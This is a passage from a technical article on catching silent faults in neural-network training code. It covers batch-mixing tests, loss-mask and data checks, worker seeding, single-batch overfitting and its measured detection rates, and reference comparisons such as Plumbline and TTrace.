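These comparisons need a tolerance too, and an untrained network can make a large fault look small. When the weights are random, attention is nearly uniform, so changing which tokens the model attends to barely affects its outputs. In an untrained MobileBERT, a small language model, the padding mask worked but changed the outputs by only about one part in a million, and Gwardys's tool wrongly reported that it had no effect. Repeating the test with trained weights should help.

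### A fault that mixed images: GCViT

The last test in the table found a fault in timm (PyTorch Image Models), a widely used library of image networks. One of these networks, GCViT (Global Context Vision Transformer), divides each image into windows. It also computes a summary of the whole image, called the global query, and uses it to process each of that image's windows.

The code arranges the windows in a batch image by image. With two images, A and B, and four windows each, the order is A A A A B B B B. Each window needs a copy of its own image's global query, a or b, so the right order for the queries is a a a a b b b b, which PyTorch's `repeat_interleave` produces. The code used `repeat`, which copies the whole list four times and gives a b a b a b a b, so half the windows received the other image's query. No shape check could catch this, because both functions return the same number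 of queries.

Gwardys ran each image alone and then in a batch of four. GCViT's logits, whose average size was 0.21, differed by up to 0.01 between the two runs. For an ordinary vision transformer, the difference was at most 0.0000001. Replacing `repeat` with `repeat_interleave` reduced GCViT's difference to 0.0000003. The network had random weights, so we can't infer from these figures how often batching would have changed a trained GCViT's predictions.

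According to Gwardys, loss and accuracy curves cannot reveal this fault. The network trains with the mixed queries and can learn to rely on them less, and nobody has a curve from a correct version to compare against. The fault also disappears when the batch contains a single image, because there is only one query to copy, so trying the model on one image would not have exposed it.

The library's changelog, *PyTorch Image Models* (2026), lists the fix under 13 October 2026. In late August, the maintainers had fixed what they called "a host of real but small" bugs that AI agents had found, but the GCViT fault remained in the 22 September release. The batch test found it without anyone having to suspect that line.

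Some correct models fail the batch test. CLIP, which matches images with captions, compares every image with every caption in the batch by design. Batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values using averages over the batch, also mixes examples during training, so the tester should run this test in evaluation mode. Graphics processors can cause false alarms too. In the LowFormer network, replacing one image changed the outputs for others by 0.017% of their scale, but the difference disappeared when Gwardys switched off fast, low-precision multiplication.

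### The data

A model can pass all these tests and still train on the wrong data. The most direct check is to read what the model receives. *Training neural networks*, a set of course slides adapted from Dmytro Mishkin's, repeats Karpathy's advice to look at the inputs right before they enter the network. Looking at the original files is not enough, because the pipeline may crop, shuffle, truncate or relabel them.

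For a language model, this means taking a finished batch, turning the token numbers back into text, and printing the target and the loss mask next to each token. The mask marks which predictions count towards the loss. Suppose a fine-tuning example asks for the capital of France, and the model should learn only the reply. The end of the printout should look like this:

| Input token | Token to predict | Counts towards the loss? |
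|---|---|---|
| ? | marker that opens the reply | No |
| marker that opens the reply | Paris | Yes |
| Paris | marker that ends the reply | Yes |
| marker that ends the reply | padding | No |

Each row can expose a different fault. If the second column repeats the first, nobody has shifted the targets by one place, and the model is learning to copy its input. If the targets are two places ahead, the pipeline and the model have probably both shifted them. If the answer in the third row is "No", the model never learns to stop, which was the fault in the GLM-5.3-Flash pipeline. This often happens when the end marker is also used as padding, because code that leaves all padding out of the loss then leaves out the real end markers too.

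The tester should print the token IDs as well as the text. Many decoding functions hide special markers by default, so an example with two opening markers can look normal. Different token sequences can also decode to the same text. A program can compare the rendered examples with the model's official template, but somebody still has to read a few, because the template doesn't show which tokens the team meant to train on.

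The equivalent check for images is to display each one as the network receives it, with its label underneath. Someone who did this for Karpathy's car classifier would soon see left-facing cars labeled "right".

How many examples to read depends on how rare a fault might be. If a fault affects 5% of examples, a random sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one. If it affects 1%, the chance is only 39%, so it helps to add the longest and shortest examples, conversations with several replies, and anything else that takes an unusual path through the code. Counting the tokens that contribute to the loss in each example, across the whole dataset, can find examples that the program cut off before the reply, because their count is zero.

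### Repeated random numbers

Some data faults are invisible in any single example. In April 2021, Tanel Pärnamaa reported on Reddit that thousands of open-source projects had such a fault. The projects loaded data with PyTorch and generated random numbers for data augmentation with NumPy, a numerical computing library.

PyTorch can start several worker processes to prepare batches in parallel. On Linux, it typically created them by copying the main process, including the state of NumPy's random number generator, so every worker drew the same sequence of random numbers. With four workers, the first four batches contained different images but received the same crops and flips. PyTorch starts new workers for each pass through the data unless the user sets it to keep the old ones. If the main process had not drawn any NumPy numbers in the meantime, the next pass repeated the same sequence. Each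 augmented image looked fine, and the network still learned, but from less varied data than its developers intended.

PyTorch added seeding for NumPy in version 1.9, announced in June 2021 (PyTorch, 2021). Each data-loading worker now gets its own seed for NumPy's global random generator, as well as for Python's and PyTorch's (PyTorch, *Source code for torch.utils.data._utils.worker*).

PyTorch's seeding does not cover every random number generator. The *torch.utils.data* documentation (PyTorch, 2025) warns that workers may still share seeds for other libraries. A dataset that creates its own NumPy generator when the program starts can have the same problem, because each worker receives a copy of that generator and PyTorch seeds only NumPy's global one. Streaming datasets have a related fault. Each worker reads the whole stream unless the programmer divides it among them, so with four workers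 the model sees every example four times per pass.

Two short tests cover these cases. The first records the random numbers that the pipeline used for each example and checks for repeated sequences across workers and across two passes. The second gives each example an ID and counts how often it appears in a pass, which should usually be once. Both tests need the same number of workers as the real run, because the faults disappear with a single process.

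### Tiny environments for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the network produces its own training data by acting, so a fault in one component soon affects the others. Andy Jones, who has written about debugging such systems, recommends starting with environments so simple that the right answer is obvious and only one or two components can be at fault.

Many systems have two learned parts. The policy chooses actions, and the value function predicts the total reward still to come. A discount factor makes later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a series of test environments could look like this:

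| Environment | What the system should learn | Likely fault if it fails but passes the ones above |
|---|---|---|
| One step, one possible action, reward always 1 | A value of 1 | Value loss or optimizer |
| One step, one action, observation randomly +1 or −1, reward equal to the observation | A value equal to the observation | The observation does not reach the value function, or its gradient is wrong |
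| Two steps, one action, reward of 1 at the end | Values of 0.9 and then 1 | Discounting, or the handling of the end of an attempt |
| One step, two actions, reward +1 for one and −1 for the other | Always choosing the first action | Policy loss, perhaps a wrong sign |
| One step, two actions, random observation, reward +1 if the action matches it and −1 if not | Always matching | The batch pairs actions with the wrong observations or rewards |

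The exact numbers can point to a specific mistake. Suppose that, in the third environment, the code ignores the end of an attempt and adds the discounted value of the next attempt's first step. The second value is then 1 plus 0.9 times the first, and the first is still 0.9 times the second. This makes them about 4.74 and 5.26 instead of the correct 0.9 and 1.

Checking that the program learns the better action is a weaker test than checking its first update by hand, because a program whose policy gradient is half the correct size will still learn that action. If the two actions give rewards of +1 and −1, and the policy chooses the better one with probability p, the expected reward is 2p − 1. Its gradient with respect to the better action's logit is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 when the policy starts by choosing each action half the time. The program's average gradient over many attempts with this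 starting policy should be close to 0.5, or −0.5 if the program minimises a loss.

### What small tests miss

A programmer who misunderstands the specification will probably write the same misunderstanding into the test. For example, someone who believes the end marker should not count towards the loss will write a mask that excludes it and a test that expects this, and the test will pass. Reading the data won't help if the same person reads it. It is safer for a second person to work out the expected results from the written specification before seeing the code. The same applies when an AI model writes the code, since its tests may repeat its misreading.

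A bug in one function can also compensate for a bug in another, a possibility raised in the course slides. For example, the image loader and the model might both swap the red and blue channels. A test of the two together would pass, and the fault would appear only when someone replaced one of them. Testing each function separately prevents one bug from hiding the other.

Each test also catches only a narrow range of bugs. Gwardys notes that the batch test detects mixing between examples but not scrambling within a single example. A function that shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way would pass this test.

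Most of the real silent faults that Gwardys examined were in the code around the model, such as the training loop, the data pipeline and the communication between processors. Small tests can catch some of these. One faulty program never cleared its gradients between steps, so each step added new gradients to the old ones. A tester can detect this by running two steps on the same batch with dropout off and a learning rate of zero. The two gradients should be equal, but in the faulty program the second is twice the first.

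Other faults appear only under conditions that a small test does not have. The DeepSeek-V4-Flash fault, for example, appeared only when the program split layers across processors. A fault can also depend on the size of the batch. Suppose a loss function counts tokens by adding 1 at a time in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training. The format cannot represent 257, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256 and the count stops there. A test on two short sentences passes, but on a real batch of 8,192 tokens the program divides the loss by 256 instead of 8,192, which makes it 32 times too large.

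## Overfitting a single batch, and how many faults such tests catch

The check that follows the unit tests runs the parts of the training setup together by training the network on one small batch until it has memorised every example. The aim is to overfit, which is normally a problem because a network that has only memorised its examples does badly on new ones.

A lenient version of the test caught only 22% of the known faults that Gwardys put into 191 working models. The test is quick, though, and has a strong reputation. According to *Overfit First*, Karpathy called skipping it the number one mistake in training neural networks, and Jeremy Howard of fast.ai made overfitting the first of three steps to a good model. Tobin, in *Troubleshooting Deep Neural Networks*, says it can catch "an absurd number of bugs".

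### Running the test

The procedure has five steps:

1. Pick between 2 and 100 examples with a mix of labels, and use exactly the same ones at every training step.
2. Turn off data augmentation, dropout and weight decay, and keep the learning rate constant.
3. Work out the lowest loss that any model could reach on this batch, and write down a pass mark.
4. Train with the real training program until the loss reaches the pass mark or the steps run out.
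5. Print each input beside its label and the model's prediction.

The learning rate has to be constant because many schedules start near zero and rise over the first thousand steps or so. A 200-step test with such a schedule could end before the weights had moved much.

A reasonable pass mark is a loss within 0.01 of the lowest possible value after a few hundred steps, with every prediction correct. If the lowest possible loss is zero, a loss of 0.01 means that the model typically gives the true label a probability of 99%. A falling loss is not enough, because a network that ignores the images can still lower its loss. If a batch for a 10-class classifier contains six cats and two dogs, such a network can learn to answer "75% cat, 25% dog" every time, which lowers its loss from 2.30 to 0.56.

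The lowest possible loss on a batch can be above zero. A guide from the security company Sophos, *debugging deep learning models* (2020), warns that a batch may contain identical examples with different labels. If a batch of eight has the same photograph twice, once labelled "cat" and once "dog", the best a model can do is give each label a probability of 50%. Each copy then has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, so the mean loss for the batch cannot fall below 2 × 0.69 / 8 = 0.17. Language models have a similar limit in pretraining, because nothing in the input determines how a text begins. With eight texts that start with different words, the first prediction has a mean loss of at least ln 8, or 2.08. If each text has 100 tokens to predict, this adds about 0.02 to the mean loss.

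Regularisation, meaning techniques that discourage memorising, can make a correct setup fail this test. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) found in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that the image classifier AlexNet could memorise randomly labelled images, but not with weight decay switched on. The first run should therefore leave regularisation out. Since that run doesn't test the regularisation code, it makes sense to repeat it with dropout and weight decay at their intended settings. The loss will probably level off a little higher, but the model should usually still get the whole batch right once dropout is switched off again.

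### What a failure suggests

A failure is worth investigating, because correct setups rarely fail this test. None of the 191 working models in Gwardys's study failed the lenient version before a fault was added to them. Most of the diagnoses below come from Tobin and Sophos.

| What the loss does | Likely causes |
|---|---|
| Stays flat | The learning rate is zero, the optimizer holds the weights of another copy of the model, or the loss has no connection to the network |
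| Rises steadily | The loss or the gradient has the wrong sign |
| Explodes or stops being a number | An exponential, logarithm or division is out of range, or the learning rate is too high |
| Swings up and down | The learning rate is too high, augmentation is still on, or the labels change places between steps |
| Levels off at the value for guessing from label frequencies | The inputs do not reach the output |
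| Levels off elsewhere above the lowest possible value | Regularisation is still on, part of the network is frozen, the learning rate is too low, or the loss function is wrong |

In the cat and dog example, a loss that levels off at 0.56 would point to the fifth row. In *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, Karpathy suggests confirming this by setting all the inputs to zero and training again. If the result is no worse, the network was not using its inputs.

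Karpathy also suggests enlarging the network for this test, but a network that fails it is seldom too small. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels to n different inputs of d numbers each. For eight colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, that is 16 + 3,072 = 3,088 weights, while the networks they trained on images of this size had more than a million.

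### Why passing proves little

The proof covers any labels, including wrong ones. The network first uses d weights to turn the d numbers in each input into a single weighted sum. With suitable weights, no two inputs get the same sum, so the inputs can be ordered from lowest to highest. Each of the network's n units outputs zero until the sum passes that unit's threshold, and one threshold is set just below each input's sum. The lowest input activates one unit, whose output weight can be set to produce that input's label. The next input activates one more unit, whose output weight can be set to produce the second label without changing the first, and so on up to the highest input. The n thresholds and n output weights account for the 2n.

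Ordinary training also finds such solutions. Zhang and colleagues gave random labels to the images in CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in 10 classes. A small version of the Inception network learned all the random labels but got 9.78% of the test images right, about the same as guessing. When trained on the true labels, it also reached 100% training accuracy, but got 85.75% of the test images right. A larger Inception network learned 95.2% of the random labels for about a million images in 1,000 classes. The team did not have to retune any settings. Some networks also memorised labels for images of pure noise.

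A network that can memorise 50,000 wrong labels can also memorise eight. If the pipeline gives each photograph the label of the next one, the loss still falls to zero and every prediction matches its label. The tester will notice the error only by looking at the photographs as well, so the last step of the procedure includes checking the inputs.

Other faults can pass for similar reasons. If the padding mask is missing, the padding is the same at every step, so the network can treat it as part of the example. If the optimizer leaves out the last layer, the earlier layers can learn to send it whatever values produce the right answers. A network that accidentally skips a layer can also pass, because the remaining layers usually have enough capacity to fit a small batch. In Gwardys's study, the test did not catch an unused layer in any of the first 103 models, although Sophos describes accidentally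 skipped layers as a very common reason for failing it.

The test also cannot detect errors in how the loss weights its terms. The loss for a batch of text is a weighted sum of non-negative token losses, so if the network can bring them all to zero, the sum is zero for any weights. A setup with the gradient accumulation error, which gives tokens the wrong weights, therefore passes. The test also misses faults in the augmentation code, such as the unswapped labels in Karpathy's car classifier, because augmentation is off during the test.

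Passing this test shows that the labels reach the loss and that the optimizer moves enough of the weights in a useful direction to fit the batch. If the batch contained different labels and the loss came close to its lowest possible value, the inputs must also reach the output.

With a language model, the tester can learn more by giving the trained model only the prompts and letting it write the answers. In training, the model predicts each token from the true tokens before it, but when it writes an answer, it has only the prompt and its own earlier tokens. If it has memorised the batch, it should reproduce the answers word for word. If a faulty mask let it see the next token during training, it has probably learned to copy that token instead of memorising the answer, and its answers will soon go wrong. If the loss left out the end marker, a model trained from scratch will probably write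 the answer and then keep going.

### Measured detection rates

Gwardys compared the single-batch test with four alternatives by fault injection, which means putting a known error into a working setup to see whether a check catches it. Gwardys started with 103 working models, most of them from three widely used libraries, and put 17 kinds of fault into them, one at a time, wherever a model had the parts the fault needed. This produced 1,411 faulty versions, or mutants. Gwardys adjusted torchtest2, the suite of 18 checks from the previous section, on these models, then froze it and tried it on 191 models from architecture families not in the first set. Putting 15 of the 17 kinds of fault into these models produced 2,561 mutants.

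To pass the study's single-batch test, a training setup only had to reduce the loss by 10% within 100 steps. The weakest alternative was a smoke test, which checks that one training step runs and gives a finite loss. The others were torchtest, an older library with four checks, and a monitor that checks for symptoms such as exploding gradients during 100 training steps.

| Check | Mutants caught, first 103 models | Mutants caught, 191 new models | Working models that failed, out of the 191 |
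|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke test | 3% | under 1% | 0 |
| Single batch | 24% | 22% | 0 |
| torchtest | 44% | 40% | 45 |
| Training monitor | 43% | 48% | 24 |
| torchtest2 | 78% | 78% | 11 |

A check counted as catching a mutant only if it failed on the mutant and passed on the same model without the fault. This rule matters most for torchtest, which failed on 45 working models. If every failure had counted, its detection rate on the new models would have been 64% instead of 40%.

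The results for individual faults are more informative than the totals. These are some of the figures for the first 103 models:

| Fault | Single batch | torchtest2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients are not numbers | 98% | 96% |
| Learning rate is zero | 89% | 96% |
| Loss has no connection to the network | 89% | 96% |
| Half of the input never reaches the network | 8% | 96% |
| One layer outputs only zeros | 7% | 96% |
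| Optimizer lacks the last layer | 5% | 96% |
| A layer is never used | 0% | 96% |
| Network ignores the attention mask | 0% | 93% |
| Network mixes examples in a batch | 0% | 65% |
| Dropout stays on at inference | 0% | 3% |

The single-batch test catches faults that stop the network from learning and misses nearly all the others. (torchtest2 scores only 3% on the last fault because it treats it as a warning. Counting warnings, it caught 73%.)

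On the 191 new models, the single-batch test caught at least 96% of the mutants with each of the first three faults in the table, and at most 5% of those with any other fault. Those three faults account for 569 of the 2,561 mutants, or 22%, and the test also caught 22% of all mutants. Its overall rate therefore depends mostly on which faults Gwardys chose to include. The rate would have been higher in a study with more faults that stop learning.

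A stricter pass mark would also catch more faults. A 10-class model with the extra softmax from the previous section can still lower its loss by 37%, so it passes the lenient test, but its loss can't get close to zero. torchtest2's single-batch check requires the loss to fall to a tenth of its starting value. It warned about a model whose new last layer was frozen by mistake, a real fault that the lenient version missed. The stricter target can also fail working models, since 7 of the 103 had not reached it after 200 steps. No pass mark would expose an ignored mask or mixed examples if the network can still memorise the batch.

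Gwardys also wrote 20 short programs, each with a typical bug. The single-batch test caught 6 of them, torchtest 8, the monitor 10 and torchtest2 all 20. One program that the single-batch test missed added random noise and learned how much to add. After a few updates that amount stopped being a valid number, but another line of code kept the invalid values out of the predictions, so the loss stayed finite and training continued without the noise.

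### Faults outside the model

Gwardys also examined 28 reproduced PyTorch problems from Stack Overflow. Thirteen crashed the program, six were questions rather than bugs, and nine were silent bugs. A test that uses only a model and a batch could catch only three of the silent ones. A second source was 18 real training errors published with TrainCheck, a tool that monitors training runs, and such a test could again catch only three. The rest included data lost in transfers between processors, compiler bugs and faults in distributed training.

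The first result, 3 out of 28, understates the tests' value because it counts crashes, which nobody needs a special test to notice. Across both sources, the tests could catch 6 of the 27 silent bugs (22%). Gwardys was able to reproduce five of those six, and torchtest2 flagged all five. The lenient single-batch test flagged two, but for one of them it also failed on the corrected program.

The test can catch more faults if a team runs it with its real training program, as in step 4, because it then covers the training loop too. One of the TrainCheck errors was a loop that never cleared its gradients between steps. With plain gradient descent, the accumulated gradients repeatedly carry the weights past the lowest point, so the loss typically rises and falls instead of settling.

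Repeating the test with about 1,000 examples from the real data pipeline also helps, because a larger sample is more likely to include very long texts, heavy padding and other unusual cases. The team can also measure accuracy on a few hundred held-out examples. One of the Stack Overflow bugs shuffled the inputs and labels independently. A network can memorise a batch with that fault, but it should do no better than guessing on new examples, as in the experiments with random labels.

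### How far to trust these rates

Gwardys wrote torchtest2, chose the faults and built the benchmark, and acknowledges the risk of bias. To reduce it, Gwardys selected the 191 new models before running anything on them and released the raw results. But the kinds of fault were not new, and torchtest2 has at least one check designed for each. Its 78% detection rate therefore applies to faults it was built to catch, and it would probably do worse on faults nobody had anticipated. The 95% interval of 75% to 80% accounts for the choice of models but not the choice of faults. The benchmark probably understates how many faults the single-batch test can catch, because it requires only a 10% drop in loss, which is much easier to achieve than the near-zero loss that practitioners ask for.

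Most of the models were also small versions with random weights. This seems to matter less, since torchtest2 caught 86% of mutants for 29 pretrained models and 79% for the same architectures with random weights.

Injected faults may also differ from real ones. In *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025) took real bugs with known fixes, put artificial faults into the fixed versions, and compared which test inputs exposed the real bugs and which exposed the artificial faults. Faults inserted before training resembled the real bugs more closely than faults inserted into trained networks. This is mildly reassuring because most of Gwardys's models were untrained. But Ahmed and colleagues note that real faults often combine several problems, while tools usually inject one at a time. A program with several faults may be easier to flag,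 since one is enough to fail a check, but fixing that one can leave the others in place.

Collections of real faults have their own problems. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues, 2024) examined 305 faults from five collections, not including either of Gwardys's sources. Only 47 (15%) used realistic data and matched the original report in code, fix and training data. The team then relaxed the data conditions for some fault types and tried to reproduce 90 faults, succeeding with 49.

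## Comparing each part of training with a trusted reference

Small tests miss most silent faults in the code around the model, such as the data pipeline, checkpointing and communication between processors. A team can check that code by dividing the setup into parts, defining what each part should produce, and comparing its output with a reference. A reference is a trusted result that the code under test did not produce.

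A coarse comparison can miss errors even when the reference is good. *AdNanny* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that a Microsoft team wrote to fine-tune DeepSeek-R1, a language model with 671 billion weights, on 248 processors. The team ran its version of the model and the official one on three benchmarks, and the scores differed by less than a point. It also trained a smaller model, Mistral, with its own program and with a standard one, and the results were 96.92 and 96.90 on a measure of ranking quality. These comparisons make a gross error unlikely. But the benchmarks tested only the forward pass, and Mistral lacks the expert networks that made DeepSeek-R1 hard to divide among processors. Both comparisons could have given the same results even if the program had sent some experts the wrong gradients.

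### The parts and their references

Plumbline, the system that Wen and colleagues built at Amazon, makes finer comparisons. It divides training into nine parts:

| Part | Reference | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Container image (the software bundle a job runs in) | Versions the framework declares | Exact match |
| Communication between processors | Results calculated from a formula | Exact match on every processor |
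| Data | The model's official chat template and tokenizer | Same tokens and labels in every example |
| Building and loading the model | Official configuration and original checkpoint | Exact match, and the program rejects unsupported settings |
| Saving and resuming | The run's state when it saved | Every bit matches on every processor |
| Export and serving | The original checkpoint on the same serving software | Identical weights after a step with a learning rate of zero, and the same server behaviour |
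| Loss and optimizer update | Recalculation in higher precision | Match, exactly or within rounding, and the check catches injected faults |
| One training step | The model's own published implementation | Error at most 4 times the noise floor |
| Whole run | The published recipe | The run followed the recipe and trained stably |

Most of these parts have only one correct output, so the rule can require an exact match, and even a small error in the output will fail the check. In the communication check, for example, if eight processors contribute the numbers 1 to 8 and the program adds them up, every processor should end up with 36.

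Some of the other checks need a trick to make a fault visible. If a loader skips a layer, that layer keeps its random starting weights, which look much like loaded ones. Plumbline therefore fills every weight with NaN ("not a number") before loading, so any weight the loader skips stays NaN. To check the export, it trains for one step with a learning rate of zero. This runs the usual code but should leave the weights unchanged, so the exported weights must equal the original ones. A team still needs the separate loading check, because the export check would miss a loader that transposes a matrix if the exporter transposes it back.

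Plumbline also has two rules against false passes. Where a tolerance could hide a fault, Plumbline puts that fault into a copy of the check's input, and the check passes only if it detects the fault. Plumbline also counts any comparison that can't finish as inconclusive.

### The rule for one training step

Plumbline trains the first few layers of the released model, with their real weights, for one step in the framework. It then runs the same examples through the model's published implementation on a CPU, in single precision and one document at a time. This reference therefore shares no GPU code with the framework, and it doesn't split layers across processors or pack documents together. Comparing the two sets of gradients requires a tolerance, because even correct programs round at different points and so rarely produce exactly the same gradients.

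For each group of weights, such as the attention weights or the experts, Plumbline calculates the relative error

s = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖

where g is the gradient from the framework, g_ref is the reference gradient, and ‖ ‖ is the norm, the square root of the sum of the squared values. Equal gradients give an s of 0, and a gradient of all zeros gives 1.

The double sum in DeepSeek-V4-Flash produced a large error in the gradient of the query-normalisation weights, which rescale one of the inputs to attention. The first sum already gave each of the 8 processors the full gradient, so the second made it 8 times its correct size. Therefore g = 8g_ref, and s = ‖7g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖ = 7.

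That is the error for those weights alone. If they are grouped with correct weights, the error for the whole group is smaller. For example, if they account for 1% of the norm of the group's gradient, s is 7 × 1% = 7%, and whether the group fails depends on the tolerance.

Plumbline sets the tolerance from two noise floors. The run-to-run floor is s between two runs of the same recipe. The precision floor is s between the reference in bfloat16 and the reference in single precision. Both are necessary, because a program that always adds numbers in the same order has a run-to-run floor of zero but still rounds differently from the reference. A group fails if s is more than four times the larger floor. For example, if the floors were 0.4% and 1%, the limit would be 4%. The diluted error of 7% would fail, but if the faulty weights made up only 0.5% of the norm, s would be 3.5% and the group would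 pass.

Wen and colleagues examined this check's results for three models on three frameworks. Where they knew of no defect, the unchanged recipe's error was at most 3.44 times the larger floor. Where a step had a known defect and failed, the error was at least 4.35 times that floor. A limit of 4 narrowly separates these cases, which suggests that it causes few false alarms. The figures don't show how many faults have errors below the limit, because the 4.35 comes only from steps that failed, and a step can fail only if its error is more than 4 times the floor.

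A failed comparison also doesn't show how much the fault matters. AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its size, so an error that consistently makes some gradients 8 times too large nearly cancels out. The error can still do harm if the program caps the total size of the gradient, because the inflated part uses up more of the cap and all the other updates shrink.

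Plumbline repeats the step with texts of different lengths and with each setting that the framework documents as supported, usually changing one setting at a time. A layer that is correct under the published recipe can be wrong under another setting, because changing a setting may change which code runs.

### What the comparisons found

In September and October 2026, Wen and colleagues applied these checks to 5 newly released models on 3 training frameworks, in 13 combinations. They found 61 problems, 32 of them silent.

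| What found the problem first | Problems | Silent problems |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on data, loading, saving, export, optimizer and environment | 26 | 23 |
| One-step check | 10 | 6 |
| Reading the code | 4 | 2 |
| Whole-run checks | 21 | 1 |
| Total | 61 | 32 |

The comparisons in the first two rows found 29 of the 32 silent problems. The whole-run checks found only one, but they were good at finding crashes, hangs and unstable training.

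Which check found a problem first depends partly on the order of the checks, since several of the comparisons happen before the longer training runs. A fairer measure of the whole-run checks is how many silent problems they missed, which was at least 16 of the 32. Nobody knows the equivalent figure for the comparisons.

Twenty-seven of the 61 problems came from libraries that the frameworks depend on. Developers had already fixed or reported 42 of the 61 at their source, and Wen and colleagues were the first to raise only 8 of those 42. A team that has just adopted a new model can therefore find many of its problems by reading the issue trackers of all the libraries it uses.

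### Wrong tokens and missing labels

The largest group of silent problems, 11 of the 32, involved tokens or loss masks that differed from the official release. The loss is a poor guide to such faults. For example, the GLM-5.3-Flash pipeline left the end marker of each reply out of the loss. Suppose a reply has 100 tokens with a mean loss of 1.50, followed by an end marker with a loss of 0.50. The mean should be 150.5 / 101 = 1.49, but without the end marker it is 1.50, a difference nobody would notice in a log. An exact comparison with the official release's labels would fail on every example, because each reply has one wrong label.

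The official template may not contain everything a team needs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, reports that the template for Qwen3.5 lacks the markers that Hugging Face's training library TRL uses to find the model's replies. If a user asks TRL to train only on replies, it either stops with an error or silently computes the loss on no tokens. The user has to add the markers to the template and should also check that the loss includes at least one token.

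*Bittensor Agent Arenas as a Trajectory Primitive* (2026), a paper on training a shopping agent, reports a similar problem with Qwen3. The standard template function produced a sequence that differed from the team's exported data by about twenty tokens. Before every reinforcement learning update, the team now checks that all the tokens counted in the loss decode to text from the model's replies. This check catches tokens that are wrongly counted but not tokens that are wrongly left out, such as an end marker, whereas an exact comparison catches both.

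### Updates too small to store

In another of Plumbline's cases, the optimizer used a learning rate of 0.000005 to update weights stored in bfloat16. The loss looked normal, but 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed in a step kept their old values.

The cause is rounding. Bfloat16 keeps only 8 significant binary digits, so near 0.02 the numbers it can represent are about 0.000122 apart. An update smaller than half that gap, 0.000061, rounds back to the old value. AdamW typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate, which here is one-twelfth of that threshold. The next update starts from the same stored value, so even a thousand such updates in the same direction would have no effect.

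The usual remedy is to keep a master copy of the weights in single precision and round only the copy used for the calculations. Thirteen updates then add up to 0.000065 in the master copy, which is enough to change the rounded copy. Without a master copy, weights above a certain size never change. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) puts that size at 256 to 512 times the learning rate, which is 0.0013 to 0.0026 for Plumbline.

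How much this harms the model depends on the learning rate. Singh (2026), in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, fine-tuned the robot-control model π0.5 with and without a master copy and measured how often it completed its tasks:

| Learning rate | Success without master copy | Success with master copy | Final loss without | Final loss with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
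| Default | 89.0% | 97.7% | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Ten times lower | 5.1% | 80.9% | 0.25 | 0.19 |

At the lower rate, even the runs with a master copy needed more training, so the large gap may partly reflect how early the runs were stopped. But the loss fell in the faulty runs too, and a team without a corrected run for comparison would have had no reason to find 0.25 suspicious. Singh found that 9 of 12 open programs for training such models have a default or documented recipe that stores trainable weights in bfloat16 without a master copy. Five of the nine train only small added layers at high learning rates, where updates as large as the learning rate are not lost to rounding.

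A check for this fault has to examine the model that the program actually builds. Singh read the code of LeRobot, a popular robotics library, and judged the default recipe for a smaller model to be safe. But when Singh ran the setup, 96.6 million of the 99.9 million trainable weights were in bfloat16, because one part of the model had inherited the format from another part's configuration.

Plumbline can detect lost updates by recalculating the update in double precision from the framework's gradients and comparing the result with the framework's update. This check tests only the optimizer because it takes the gradients as given, so the one-step check has to test the gradients.

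### A resumed run that loses count

Five of the silent problems appeared when a run resumed from a checkpoint, including the GLM-5.3-Flash case where the optimizer's step count was lost. Losing that count can matter with an optimizer like AdamW, which keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. Both averages start at zero, so AdamW scales them up in the early steps by factors that depend on the step count.

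If a resumed run restores AdamW's two running averages but restarts the step count, its updates will be too small. With common default settings, the program's first step multiplies the first average by 10 and the second by 1,000, although neither needs scaling any more. The update is proportional to the first average divided by the square root of the second, so it is 10 / √1,000, or about 0.32, times its proper size. After 1,000 steps, updates are still about 20% too small.

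A team could instead compare the loss of a resumed run with that of an uninterrupted one. Wen and colleagues report that Megatron-Bridge, an NVIDIA library, requires the two losses to agree within 1%. That rule would have caught the GLM-5.3-Flash fault, which shifted the loss by up to 3.7%. But a fault that shifted the loss by 0.5% would pass, even though 0.5% is 25 times the difference between repeated runs. Comparing the saved and restored states bit by bit needs no tolerance and also shows which value is wrong.

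### When the reference has the same fault

A comparison can't detect a fault that the reference shares. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, found an example in reinforcement learning for language models. The optimizer updates a master copy of the weights in single precision, while a separate program generates the training texts from a copy rounded to bfloat16. At a typical learning rate, only 0.4% to 0.5% of the rounded weights changed at each step, so the copy that generated the texts was 50 to 150 steps behind the master copy.

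Training frameworks compare the probabilities that the training program and the text generator assign to each token. The two agreed closely throughout, with a mean difference of about 0.01 in the logarithm of the probability, because both calculate with rounded weights. The check was accurate, but it did not measure the effect of the rounding. The difference between probabilities calculated with the master copy of the weights and with the rounded copy grew to between 0.10 and 0.45. At 0.45, one probability is about 1.6 times the other.

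The code was meant to round to the nearest value, so whether this lag is a fault depends on the specification. Gao and Gao tested two changes together, a rounding method that is correct on average and a loss computed on the rounded copy. The combination did better in 18 of 25 matched pairs of runs, about equally well in 6 and worse in 1, although the lag seemed to help on one task.

### TTrace: one processor as the reference for many

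A team can also use a simple version of its own program as the reference for a complicated one. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) checks a training step divided among several processors by comparing it with the same step on one processor. The Plumbline paper's reference list gives TTrace as the earlier version of nnTrace, which appeared at NeurIPS in 2026.

TTrace gives both programs the same weights and data and runs each for one training step. It records the arrays of numbers that enter and leave each part of the network, in the forward pass and during the gradient calculation. When a program runs on several processors, each array is split into pieces, so TTrace joins the pieces and reports any that overlap, conflict or are missing. It then compares each complete array with the matching array from the single-processor run.

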